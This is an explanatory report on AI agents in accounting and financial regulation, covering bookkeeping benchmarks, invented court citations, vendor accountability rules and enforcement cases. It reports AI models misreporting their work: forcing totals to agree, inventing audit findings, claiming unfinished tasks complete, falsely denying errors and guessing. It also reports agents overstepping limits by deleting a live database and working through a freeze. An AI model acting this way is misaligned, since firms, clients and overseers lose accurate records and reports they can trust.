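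These numbers overstate how often agents fail at ordinary bookkeeping. The designers picked tasks on which three leading models had already scored badly, and left out any task that needed a person's input, so the agents couldn't ask the questions a junior accountant would. Mercor sells training data and Ramp sells an accounting agent, so both have a commercial interest in the subject, though a low score does little to promote Ramp's product.

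Benchek and colleagues examined 74 poor attempts by the top three models. Faulty reasoning was the main cause in 79% of Claude Fable 5's failures, 75% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 59% of Muse Spark 1.1's. None of the failures came from misusing a tool. The agent often opened the right documents and computed the right figures but then applied the wrong rule. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as written permission from a donor and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. The report existed, so a reviewer who checked only whether the entry had a supporting document would have approved the release.

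Another task involved a law firm that advances costs for its clients and recovers them later. Muse Spark 1.1 had to check whether the firm had recorded those costs properly. It found that the client cost account was zero in both the ledger and the supporting schedule, confirmed that several other totals agreed, and reported that the ledger needed no dollar adjustment. In fact, the account was zero because the firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as its own expense instead of as recoverable costs. The model treated the matching zeros as evidence that nothing was missing, and a reviewer misses the £600 plug by making the same mistake.

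Scores have risen quickly. The top score was 71.5% by late November 2026, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* attributes that score to Google's Gemini 4 Argon and lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%, differences well within the margin of error. Mercor has since cut the test to 100 tasks and now averages four runs instead of three, so part of the increase may come from these changes. The best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

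Models score higher on DualEntry's test than on APEX-Accounting, partly because it consists of about a hundred short questions, some of them multiple-choice. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* ranked Grok 4.5 first among 42 models in August, with 84.2%. The company's co-founder told Accounting Today, in *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, that AI speeds up accounting but needs "system-level controls and validation", a conclusion that suits DualEntry because it sells accounting software. ERP News' *AI Still Falls Short of End-to-End Accounting, Despite Benchmark Gains* covers the April round, when the top score was 79.2%, and describes the same pattern, with models doing well on structured tasks and worse on work with many steps.

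### Entries that balance but have the wrong evidence

An auditor who doubts an entry follows its reference to a source document. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether models get those references right. They gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts from invented businesses, and asked for journal entries that cited their source documents, plus a final balance sheet. The best model, GPT-5, got the balance sheet exactly right in 46% of cases.

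One model, Gemini 3 Flash, cited the wrong documents in 52% of the entries where it had the right accounts and amount. A firm that checked only the figures would have passed all of these. Telling the model more firmly to cite carefully lowered the rate by just 1.4 percentage points. Removing irrelevant documents from the bundle lowered it by 26 points, which suggests that an agent should receive only the documents for the job, not the whole client folder.

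Tumpati and colleagues also tested a remedy many firms would think of. A program calculated the balance sheet from the model's own entries, showed the model where its reported balance sheet differed, and allowed one revision. In three models, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But some of the bundles contained a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice whose lines did not add up to its total, and the right response was to name the contradiction and post nothing. With the feedback, the share of these cases handled correctly fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash, though the last drop could be chance. Telling a model that two totals disagree apparently makes it more likely to force them to agree, even when the firm needs to know about the disagreement. These are cheaper or older models, and the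 effect was smaller in those that were already better at spotting contradictions, so the strongest current models may be less affected.

Agents can also add false material when their job is to check someone else's records. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, had agents audit the tax filings of synthetic Brazilian companies, and priced each error they missed using the fines in Brazilian law. Even when no money is missing, a fault in how a filing is presented carries a fine of 0.5% of annual gross revenue, or R$50,000 for a company with revenue of R$10 million. When Theodoro and Theodoro added an agent's findings to those of a strong set of fixed rules, the agent contributed 9 real errors and 123 false ones. Somebody has to investigate each false finding, and any that stays in the audit file is itself a fabricated entry.

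The same model did better when it only transcribed the scanned pages and fixed rules did all the checking. The total cost was lower in 54 of 60 companies and higher in none. Theodoro and Theodoro call their results exploratory, partly because a safeguard in the scoring failed. The data is also artificial. Still, the result is plausible because a fixed rule can't invent a finding to please the reader, although it will miss anything its author didn't foresee, such as a date in an unfamiliar format.

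### Guesses, and work reported as finished

A supervisor who reads only an agent's closing message will miss any problem left out of it. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

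This was a step back in one respect after much progress. In a September simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra had drawn roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. So a model can get better at staying within its authority even as it gets worse at reporting what it couldn't do.

An agent in an accounts department might have to reconcile twelve client accounts when the statement for one of them is missing. If it reconciles eleven and reports that the reconciliation is complete, everything it posted may be correct, but the manager ticks off twelve accounts and nobody asks the bank for the missing statement. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor safeguard, as the Sage test agent's false denial showed. A program that counts the statements the agent opened would catch the omission.

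Models also differ a great deal in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

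These percentages leave out the questions the model answered correctly, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of all answers are wrong. Suppose an agent has to assign 1,000 invoices to expense accounts and can't work out the right account for 50 of them. If the test rates carried over, a model with a 59% rate would post about 30 of these to a wrong account, and one with a 4% rate would post two and send back 48. The rates may well not carry over, since answering general knowledge questions is a different task from coding invoices, and the form in the accounting software may not accept "don't know" as an answer. But the differences are so wide that a firm should probably measure the rate on its own invoices before it picks a model. Choosing a model that rarely guesses needn't mean giving up much accuracy, since Gemini 4 Argon, which has the lowest of these rates, also leads APEX-Accounting.

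### Invented citations in court filings

Legal briefs cite earlier cases to support their arguments. Each citation lists two names, a volume, a court, a page and a year, a regular form that language models imitate easily. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which made the problem famous, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited six decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

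Penalties have since grown. In March 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each in *Whiting v. City of Athens* over invented and misdescribed citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of well over a thousand court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. Many involve people who represented themselves. The database can include only inventions that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about, so it is a poor guide to how many briefs contain one.

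False citations have also reached English courts. In a claim for about £90 million against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited in support did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor put it before the court without checking it. When the High Court dealt with this case and a similar one in June 2025, it warned that the worst cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police.

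In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee for a government report that contained the same kind of error. The Australian government had paid it about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a model from OpenAI. The government department said the report's recommendations hadn't changed, but even if that's right, a client who finds invented material in a report has reason to doubt the rest of it.

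In each of these cases, an AI tool wrote a draft and a person submitted it. The people who signed the briefs had their own duty to check them, and they didn't. Well-documented cases of an agent submitting a false filing by itself are hard to find, unsurprisingly, since few UK financial firms report giving agents broad autonomy. If an agent did file such a brief or return by itself, the first person to read the false citation or figure might be the judge or the tax inspector.

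## Why does the regulator hold the firm responsible and not the vendor?

If an agent sends a wrong capital return to the FCA, the FCA will take it up with the firm that owed the return. The firm may be right to blame the model, but it still has to correct the return and face any penalty. Financial regulators in the US, the UK and the EU all let a firm hand work to a supplier, but the firm keeps the legal duty to see that the work meets the required standard. They developed this rule for outsourced back offices and data centres, long before AI agents were on sale.

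### The duties come with the licence

Some activities, such as taking deposits or managing other people's investments, require a licence. In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 prohibits anyone from carrying on a regulated activity as a business without authorisation or an exemption. To get authorisation, a firm must satisfy the regulator that it has enough money, suitable people and a business that officials can supervise. In return, for as long as it holds the licence, the firm must supervise its own operations, keep accurate records and look after its clients' interests.

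A software company that sells an agent to a bank has usually not applied for FCA authorisation, so the FCA has not vetted its directors and has no licence it can threaten to withdraw. In practice, the FCA acts through the bank, which it can fine, restrict or order to stop using the agent.

Under the present rule, clients complain to the broker they signed up with, and the broker argues with its suppliers afterwards. If the duty moved with the work, a broker could pass its client records to an unlicensed company with no assets and refer every complaint there. Clients would have to work out whether the model, the agent product or the hosting service had failed before they knew whom to pursue.

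US banking is a partial exception to the rule that supervisors have no direct power over vendors. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal bank regulators can examine many of the services that outside companies perform for banks, much as if the bank performed them itself. The SEC and FINRA have no equivalent general power over the vendors that brokers and advisers use.

### What the rules require

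The main rule for US brokers, FINRA Rule 3110, requires each broker to run a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law, and places "final responsibility for proper supervision" on the broker. FINRA wrote the rule mainly with employees in mind and extended it to vendors through guidance. In its 2005 notice on outsourcing, FINRA warned that handing a function to a vendor "does not relieve members of their ultimate responsibility" for compliance (quoted in Orrick's *FINRA reminds firms of third-party supervisory obligations*, 2021). FINRA restated this in *Regulatory Notice 21-29* in August 2021 and applied it to sub-vendors too.

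According to the consultancy ACA Global, the duty covers what FINRA calls "covered activities", meaning those the broker would have to supervise if it performed them itself. Keeping client accounts is one of them, so a broker that buys an agent to reconcile those accounts must supervise the agent's work, even if the vendor runs the agent on its own servers and rents the model from a third company.

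In June 2024 FINRA applied the same reasoning to language models in Regulatory Notice 24-09, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*. The notice created no new duties. According to Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks*, FINRA describes its rules as "intended to be technology neutral" and applies them to third-party AI as well as tools the broker builds.

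The SEC's compliance rule, Rule 206(4)-7, requires investment advisers to adopt written policies reasonably designed to prevent breaches of the Investment Advisers Act, review them at least once a year and appoint a chief compliance officer. The rule doesn't mention vendors. An adviser that uses one stays responsible because the Act binds the adviser, which also owes its clients a fiduciary duty (a duty to put their interests first) that it can't sign away. In 2022 the SEC proposed a separate rule on how advisers should choose and monitor vendors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025, leaving advisers' existing duties unchanged.

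The UK rules are more explicit. Under SYSC 8, the outsourcing chapter of the FCA's Handbook, a firm that outsources an important function "remains fully responsible for discharging all of its obligations". Its senior people may not delegate their responsibility, and its obligations to clients must stay the same. The firm must also ensure that it, its auditors and the regulator can access data about the outsourced work, so the FCA can get information from a company it doesn't supervise. The Prudential Regulation Authority has similar expectations of banks and insurers.

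A firm is responsible for an agent's actions even if using the model doesn't count as outsourcing, because if no outside company is doing the work, the firm is doing it. A firm might argue that paying for access to a model is more like buying a spreadsheet program than hiring a bookkeeping company. That could spare it some of the outsourcing requirements, although the Prudential Regulation Authority also expects banks to manage supplier arrangements that aren't outsourcing.

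In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial businesses since January 2025. Firms that rely on outside technology services must "remain fully responsible" at all times for complying with DORA and the rest of financial law. They must also keep a register of their technology contracts and plan how they would leave a supplier that supports an important function.

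Law firms have much the same rule. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's code holds a firm accountable "where your work is carried out through others", and US lawyers must supervise the non-lawyers who assist them.

A firm can be responsible for an agent's actions without having to guarantee the result. A broker whose agent posts a wrong entry hasn't necessarily broken Rule 3110, since a reasonably designed system can still let an error through. This defence is weaker under other duties, such as the FCA's rules on client assets, which require a firm to keep its records in a way that "ensures their accuracy". A firm whose ledger is wrong will struggle to defend itself by showing that its procedures were sensible.

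### Who could prevent the harm more cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For many agent failures, that seems to be the vendor. It designs the product, decides when to update it and can see failures across all its customers, while each customer sees only its own. It can also fix a fault once for everybody. Suppose the vendor could build a missing safeguard for £500,000, and 1,000 customers could each work around the gap for £20,000. The customers would spend £20 million in total, 40 times what the vendor would have spent to provide the same protection.

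Vendors can fix some problems that their customers can't, as the deletion at PocketOS shows. Crane could not have added a 48-hour delay to Railway's API, but Railway could, and when it did so after the accident, it protected every customer who used that route. Similarly, a bank can't train a vendor's model out of its tendency to guess. Many firms also depend on vendors for important AI. The Bank of England and FCA survey found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, the ones whose failure would matter most (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

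The regulator holds the firm responsible because the vendor knows the product but not the job the firm uses it for. A vendor such as Anthropic can't tell which of a broker's accounts hold client money, whether an access token permits posting, or whether anyone reads the exceptions report on Fridays. The firm decides all of these, and it can also decide not to use an agent for the job. The table shows what the firm and the vendor could each have done in four of the earlier cases.

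| What went wrong | What the vendor could change | What the customer could change |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deleted PocketOS's live database | Railway could delay deletions on every route | PocketOS could store tokens where the agent can't read them |
| Lemkin's agent worked through a freeze | Replit could separate test and live databases | Lemkin could keep a copy of the data elsewhere |
| Yue's agent apparently lost an instruction | OpenClaw's developers could exempt standing instructions from compaction | Yue could give the agent read-only access |
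| An adviser's agent hid a £600 difference | The software maker could offer an "unresolved" status | The adviser could have a person check entries with no invoice |

A supervisor has a strong practical reason to start with the firm. The changes a firm can make work even if the vendor does nothing, and most of them would also limit the damage from faults that nobody has discovered yet. Changes by the vendor, though, would protect all its customers, including careless ones.

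Defenders of the rule also argue that splitting responsibility makes both sides less careful. Suppose an agent error would cost £1 million, and a £30,000 yearly check would cut its probability from 5% to 1%. The check saves an expected £40,000 a year, so a firm that bears the whole loss will pay for it. If the vendor bears half the loss, the check saves the firm only £20,000, and the firm will skip it. The vendor may skip worthwhile precautions of its own for the same reason.

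This arithmetic also counts against the present rule, because a vendor that bears none of the loss has no direct financial reason to take precautions. It may still take them to keep its customers. A large bank can threaten to leave, but a two-partner advice firm has little hope of getting an AI company to change its product and may not be able to tell that the product is at fault.

The calculation also assumes a single fixed loss to divide, but regulators can place duties on the vendor without reducing the firm's, so that each faces its own penalty. The argument about shared care therefore counts strongly against excusing a firm because its vendor was also at fault, but only weakly against supervising vendors as well. The vendor's advantage is greatest for faults that all customers share and cannot see, such as the effect of a model update. For access, approval and the choice of task, the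 case for holding the firm responsible is hard to argue against.

### Supervising critical providers directly

The UK has begun to supervise some vendors directly, as well as the firms that use them. Since a 2023 change in the law, the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) sets out how it applies the legal criteria. The regulators can then gather information from the supplier, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

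The Treasury designated its first four critical third parties in July 2026, all of them cloud providers from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites as background an October 2025 cloud outage that hit numerous financial firms and a January report on AI in finance by the House of Commons Treasury Committee. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

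The Treasury's list of designated companies includes Google, Amazon and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google develops its own models, and Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their clouds, so some banks' agents already run on a designated company's infrastructure. But the Treasury designated these companies as cloud providers, and oversight applies only to their systemic services to the financial sector. This doesn't necessarily mean that the Bank of England examines AI models such as Google's Gemini.

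Designating an AI company as a critical third party could help more with updates than with false entries. Oversight covers "the resilience of the services", in the words of the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, and a model can be available all year while wrongly posting supplier refunds to miscellaneous expense. Updates are better covered because the regulators' rules require critical third parties to manage changes to their systemic services. The regime exists to prevent shared failures, such as an update that alters the behaviour of agents at 40 banks on the same morning, which no single bank could foresee.

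A firm that buys from a supplier designated as a critical third party keeps all of its own regulatory duties. In a letter reproduced in Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026), the minister, Rachel Blake, wrote that designation implies no judgement on the quality, security or reliability of a supplier's services and "does not diminish the responsibilities of regulated firms". The FCA also says that designation isn't authorisation, so a salesperson who presents it as an endorsement is misdescribing it.

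DORA created a similar regime in the EU. The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, published their first list of critical technology providers in November 2025. The 19 companies on it included the big cloud companies, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg and several telecoms and data-centre operators, but none whose main business is developing AI models. The authorities can inspect a critical provider and make recommendations to it. If it refuses to supply information or submit to an inspection, they can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The strongest measure still works through the financial firms. If a provider ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order firms to suspend their use of its service.

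### When a vendor needs its own licence

A vendor that does the regulated work itself may no longer be treated as just a supplier, whatever it calls its product. When a wealth manager's staff use an agent to research funds and then advise their client, the wealth manager is giving the advice. But if the vendor offers the agent directly to savers and the agent tells each of them which fund to buy, the vendor may well be advising on investments, which requires authorisation in the UK.

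US law makes a similar distinction. An investment adviser is, broadly, anyone in the business of giving advice about securities for pay. The Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that the publisher of a genuine, impersonal investment newsletter didn't have to register. A vendor would find it hard to make the same argument for an agent that asks about a customer's age, savings and debts before it recommends a fund. When deciding whether a company is a broker, the SEC looks closely at how it earns its money. A vendor that charges a broker a flat subscription is less likely to be treated as a broker itself than one that takes a share of each trade its agent places.

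FINRA's guidance also limits what a broker can outsource to an unlicensed company. If a vendor's staff do work that requires registration, FINRA generally treats them as people associated with the broker, who must register and hold the necessary qualifications. FINRA registers people who have passed its exams, so it's hard to see how a vendor could meet that requirement with an AI agent alone.

General-purpose assistants are a harder case, because people ask them about money even though their makers don't sell them as financial advisers. The Mills Review urged the FCA to examine whether tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini should come under financial regulation, as The News International's *UK regulator may bring ChatGPT, Claude under its rules* (2026) reported in July. That recommendation mostly concerns agents that consumers choose for themselves, so it would make little difference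 to a bank that uses Claude to reconcile its ledger.

A vendor can also choose to seek a licence. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, a law firm built around a language model that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The regulator approved it on the basis that the system would need the client's approval before each step and would not propose case law, which language models sometimes invent. Because Garfield both builds the tool and holds the licence, the accountability gap is narrower than at an ordinary law firm, but some gap remains if Garfield relies on another company's model.

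### Making AI developers liable

Another way to hold vendors accountable is to let people sue them. The most far-reaching federal proposal in the US is the bipartisan SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy. Its sponsors announced an outline on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties for the most advanced models, but not liability to victims. A discussion draft followed within weeks. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, though most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Congress has not passed the bill.

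Suppose the draft bill became law and a bank's agent wiped a customer's payment history. The customer would seem to be a third party and could perhaps sue the model's developer. It is less clear that the bank would count as a third party, since it chose the agent, connected it to the records and wrote the instructions. The developer would also argue that the model did what the bank's instructions implied, and that the damage came from the access the bank gave it. Because the bill is aimed at frontier models, it might not cover a small company that builds an accounting agent on someone else's model.

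Other proposals divide liability differently. The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan proposed in October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models that are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A bank could be one of those users. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists liability and redress among the gaps in how the country governs AI, along with the lack of statutory powers to access models.

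The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that would make developers of frontier models strictly liable, meaning that a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. It argues that this would push developers to make models safe before release. The bill would also void contracts that oblige others to cover a frontier developer's losses. Without such a provision, a developer with enough bargaining power could accept liability to the public but use its terms of service to make the bank reimburse it.

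A right to sue the developer would give the customer, and possibly the bank, another source of compensation. The bank would still hold the licence, and its supervisor would still expect it to restore the payment history and explain why the agent had been able to erase it.

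## What happened to firms whose automated systems went wrong?

US and UK regulators penalised financial firms for faulty automation long before those firms used AI agents. Most of the US cases ended in a settlement, in which the firm accepts a penalty without admitting or denying the regulator's findings. The published facts in those cases are therefore the regulator's account, which no court has tested.

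### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August, its order router, the program that splits up customers' orders and sends them to exchanges, spent 45 minutes trading shares that neither Knight nor its customers wanted. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to one server that a technician missed.

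Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on a feature called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold, and it didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete. The technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers. When flagged orders reached the eighth, they started Power Peg, which sent orders to the market without stopping.

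Only 212 customer orders went through Power Peg, but they produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight had several chances to prevent this or cut it short. It had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the new code. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Senior staff watched the account grow on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits. Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair the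 router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to stop erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. The SEC also criticised Knight's response to an accident in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

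Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Even if a manager had spotted the problem immediately, a ten-minute delay in finding someone who could disconnect the router would have cost the firm about $100 million at that rate.

### Changes to live systems

Interactive Brokers, a large online broker, got into trouble because of an update that worked as its designer intended but relied on a bad assumption. Brokers lend out shares for a fee, but Rule 15c3-3 requires them to keep control of the shares that customers have fully paid for. Suppose customers own 10,000 shares of a company and the broker has lent out 3,000 of them. If its software counts on borrowers returning those 3,000 today and they don't, the broker has a segregation deficit, and its customers could lose money if the broker fails.

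*How Regulatory Enforcement Is Shaping AI Compliance on Wall Street* (Sallis, Mortimore and Kabalaoui, 2026), a review by three lawyers at Husch Blackwell, describes what FINRA found at a firm that had updated its lending algorithm. After the update, the algorithm relied on returns that never came, which created or increased deficits on more than 800 occasions. The deficits totalled about $30 million, or less than $40,000 each on average. The firm's written procedures didn't cover how to find or fix such deficits, and it had no system to detect their cause.

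The person who devised and approved the updates led about 20 developers but wasn't registered with FINRA, and no registered person was directly involved. Anyone who oversees securities lending must register, according to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $475k fine on Interactive Brokers*, so this breached Rule 1210 on registration. FINRA also found breaches of Rule 3110, the supervision rule, and Rule 2010, a general standard of conduct. The firm accepted a censure, which is a formal reprimand, and the $475,000 fine. A firm whose vendor updates an agent's model overnight has a similar problem, except that nobody at the firm approves the update.

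Two Sigma is a New York hedge fund manager that trades largely by computer model. According to Sallis and colleagues, it discovered in March 2019 that many employees could change a database of settings for its live trading models without review or approval. Employees warned about this, but the firm did not fix the problem for years. Between November 2021 and August 2023, one of its modellers used this access to make unauthorised changes to 14 live models. As a result, some funds ended up more than $400 million better off, and others about $165 million worse off.

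Two Sigma repaid the $165 million. In January 2025 the SEC also fined its two advisory companies $45 million each, $90 million in total, for violations that included breaching their fiduciary duty to clients. The funds had gained overall from the changes, but that evidently didn't spare the companies a fine. The $90 million covered both the open access and severance agreements, signed by nearly 300 people, that made departing employees declare they hadn't complained to the government.

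### Brex Treasury and its vendors

Brex Treasury offered cash management accounts to companies and used an algorithm to check who was behind each application. FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $900k fine on Brex Treasury* describes the algorithm in detail. At first Brex asked only for each owner's name and phone number. If an outside data vendor had a similar person on file, Brex got that person's date of birth, address and identification number from the vendor. The applicant hadn't supplied these details, so the check couldn't detect an applicant who didn't know them.

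From January 2021 Brex collected all the details itself, but it accepted an owner if the name, the identification number, and either the date of birth or the address matched. It also ran fraud checks, some of which used a vendor's fraud score. The score came with codes for particular problems, such as an identity reported stolen.

By then Brex also had a machine-learning model that scored the risk of each account, and applications with low enough scores could skip manual review of certain fraud checks. Brex had built the model mainly on data from its existing customers, which were medium-sized companies and venture-backed start-ups. It then used the model on small businesses, which were riskier partly because fewer of them had professional investors or came through Brex's partners. Brex had no reasonable procedures for designing, testing and validating the model, so nobody established whether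 a low score indicated the same level of risk for a small business as for a venture-backed start-up.

Brex approved hundreds of potentially fraudulent accounts in 2020 and 2021. The account holders typically deposited money from an outside account and spent it before the deposit failed. They attempted more than $15 million in such transactions, and in most cases Brex couldn't recover what they had spent. In August 2024 it agreed to a $900,000 fine for breaching FINRA Rule 2010 and Rule 3310(b), which is part of FINRA's rule on money-laundering controls.

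Sallis and colleagues conclude from this case that when a firm loses control of AI tools it bought from a vendor, FINRA will take action against the firm, not the vendor. The rules support this conclusion, since a firm can't outsource its duties. But the case supports it only weakly, because Brex developed the risk model itself. Vendors supplied identity data and a fraud score, and FINRA objected to how Brex used them.

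A settlement that BofA Securities and Merrill Lynch signed two days before Brex's supports the lesson better. According to FINRA (2024), the two firms relied on third-party software to detect market manipulation, such as wash trades, in which somebody in effect trades with himself. They paid $3 million because the software's settings were too narrow and nobody reviewed the alerts from three of its detection patterns. For over a year, Merrill also had no system to detect several kinds of manipulation in shares traded off the main exchanges, because it hadn't bought the vendor's data feed for those shares. The firms discovered the unreviewed alerts only when they answered a regulator's inquiry.

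Two smaller cases also involved vendors. Interactive Brokers paid $125,000 for inadequately supervising vendor-provided tax disclosures to bond customers, according to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $125k fine on Interactive Brokers for alleged rule violations*. The online broker Stash Capital paid $450,000, according to Nicholson's *FINRA Fines Stash Capital $450K for AML, Identity Theft Program Failures*. FINRA accepted that settlement on 20 March 2026, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).

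FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Customer Identification and Identity Theft Prevention Program*, apparently a summary of the Stash settlement, describes a mix of in-house and third-party identity checks. When the first check rejected an application or was inconclusive, the firm ran more automated checks, which didn't address the reason for the rejection.

The vendors weren't punished in these cases, but that is little evidence of who was to blame, because FINRA can't fine a software company and would have pursued the firm whoever was at fault. The firms could also have prevented most of these failures by changing a setting or reading the alerts. It is still unclear how FINRA would treat a firm for a defect that only the vendor could have known about, such as an unannounced change to a model.

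### BeAccount's frozen business

BeAccount, a UK payments company that also traded as Payine, was licensed to issue electronic money and make payments. The FCA's *First Supervisory Notice* (2025), dated 17 December, barred it from doing either without written consent. BeAccount also had to return its customers' money and tell all of them about the restrictions by 24 December. The notice imposed no fine, but a ban on making payments can easily cost a payments company more than a fine would.

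*Using Automated Compliance?* (Chmiel, 2026) and other articles made the case known in January as a warning about automated compliance. The FCA's findings give that view some support. It reviewed nine customer files, rated all of them inadequate and found "an overreliance on automated screening", notably in searches for bad press about customers. For three customers, the software's reports said that data was "not received/verified", and the files contained no sign that anyone had run the reports again. In at least ten instances, a customer had completed a screening report from a country where they did not live, and there was no evidence that BeAccount had asked why.

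Much of the notice, however, is about what people did. One customer's turnover score was entered as 25 instead of 250, which helped change its rating from high risk to low risk and moved its next review from one year away to three. The officer responsible for money-laundering checks generally wrote only "approved" when approving new customers.

Chmiel and the FCA notice give different causes for the most striking failure. A US regulator had taken one customer's owner to court over illicit trading, and the case ended in fines of more than $11 million. Chmiel writes that the software flagged only criminal convictions, so staff never saw the fines. According to the FCA, BeAccount accepted the customer because the owner had no criminal record and the customer described his involvement as administrative. Staff then answered "No" to the question about regulatory sanctions, when a "Yes" would have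 barred the customer automatically. On the FCA's account, staff knew about the US case and discounted it, so better software would not have helped.

The software also raised needless alerts. BeAccount knew that one customer would receive 40 to 45 payments a month from the same source, but a general rule held one of them because more than one had arrived that day. Staff approved it within a minute, without comment. If a rule keeps stopping expected payments, staff will probably start approving its alerts without reading them.

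The FCA acted under the Electronic Money Regulations 2011, which make effective risk procedures a condition of the licence, and also cited the money-laundering regulations. It didn't have to show that any customer had laundered money.

### What the penalties were for

The size of the damage is a poor guide to the size of the penalty. At Raymond James, staff mistakenly switched on a data filter that kept more than a million mutual fund purchases out of the automated surveillance system. The group failed to supervise at least 4.7 million purchases properly and calculated that customers had overpaid by about $112,000. FINRA fined two of the group's companies a total of $1.825 million, partly for failures in reporting customer complaints.

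| Firm | Damage or exposure | Fine | Main control missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | $460 million lost by the firm | $12 million | A second check on new code, and limits that block orders |
| Two Sigma | $165 million lost by some funds | $90 million | Limits on who could change live models |
| Interactive Brokers | $30 million of segregation deficits | $475,000 | Registered approval of updates |
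| Brex Treasury | $15 million of attempted transactions | $900,000 | Tests on the new type of customer |
| Raymond James | $112,000 overpaid by customers | $1.825 million | A check that all purchases reached surveillance |

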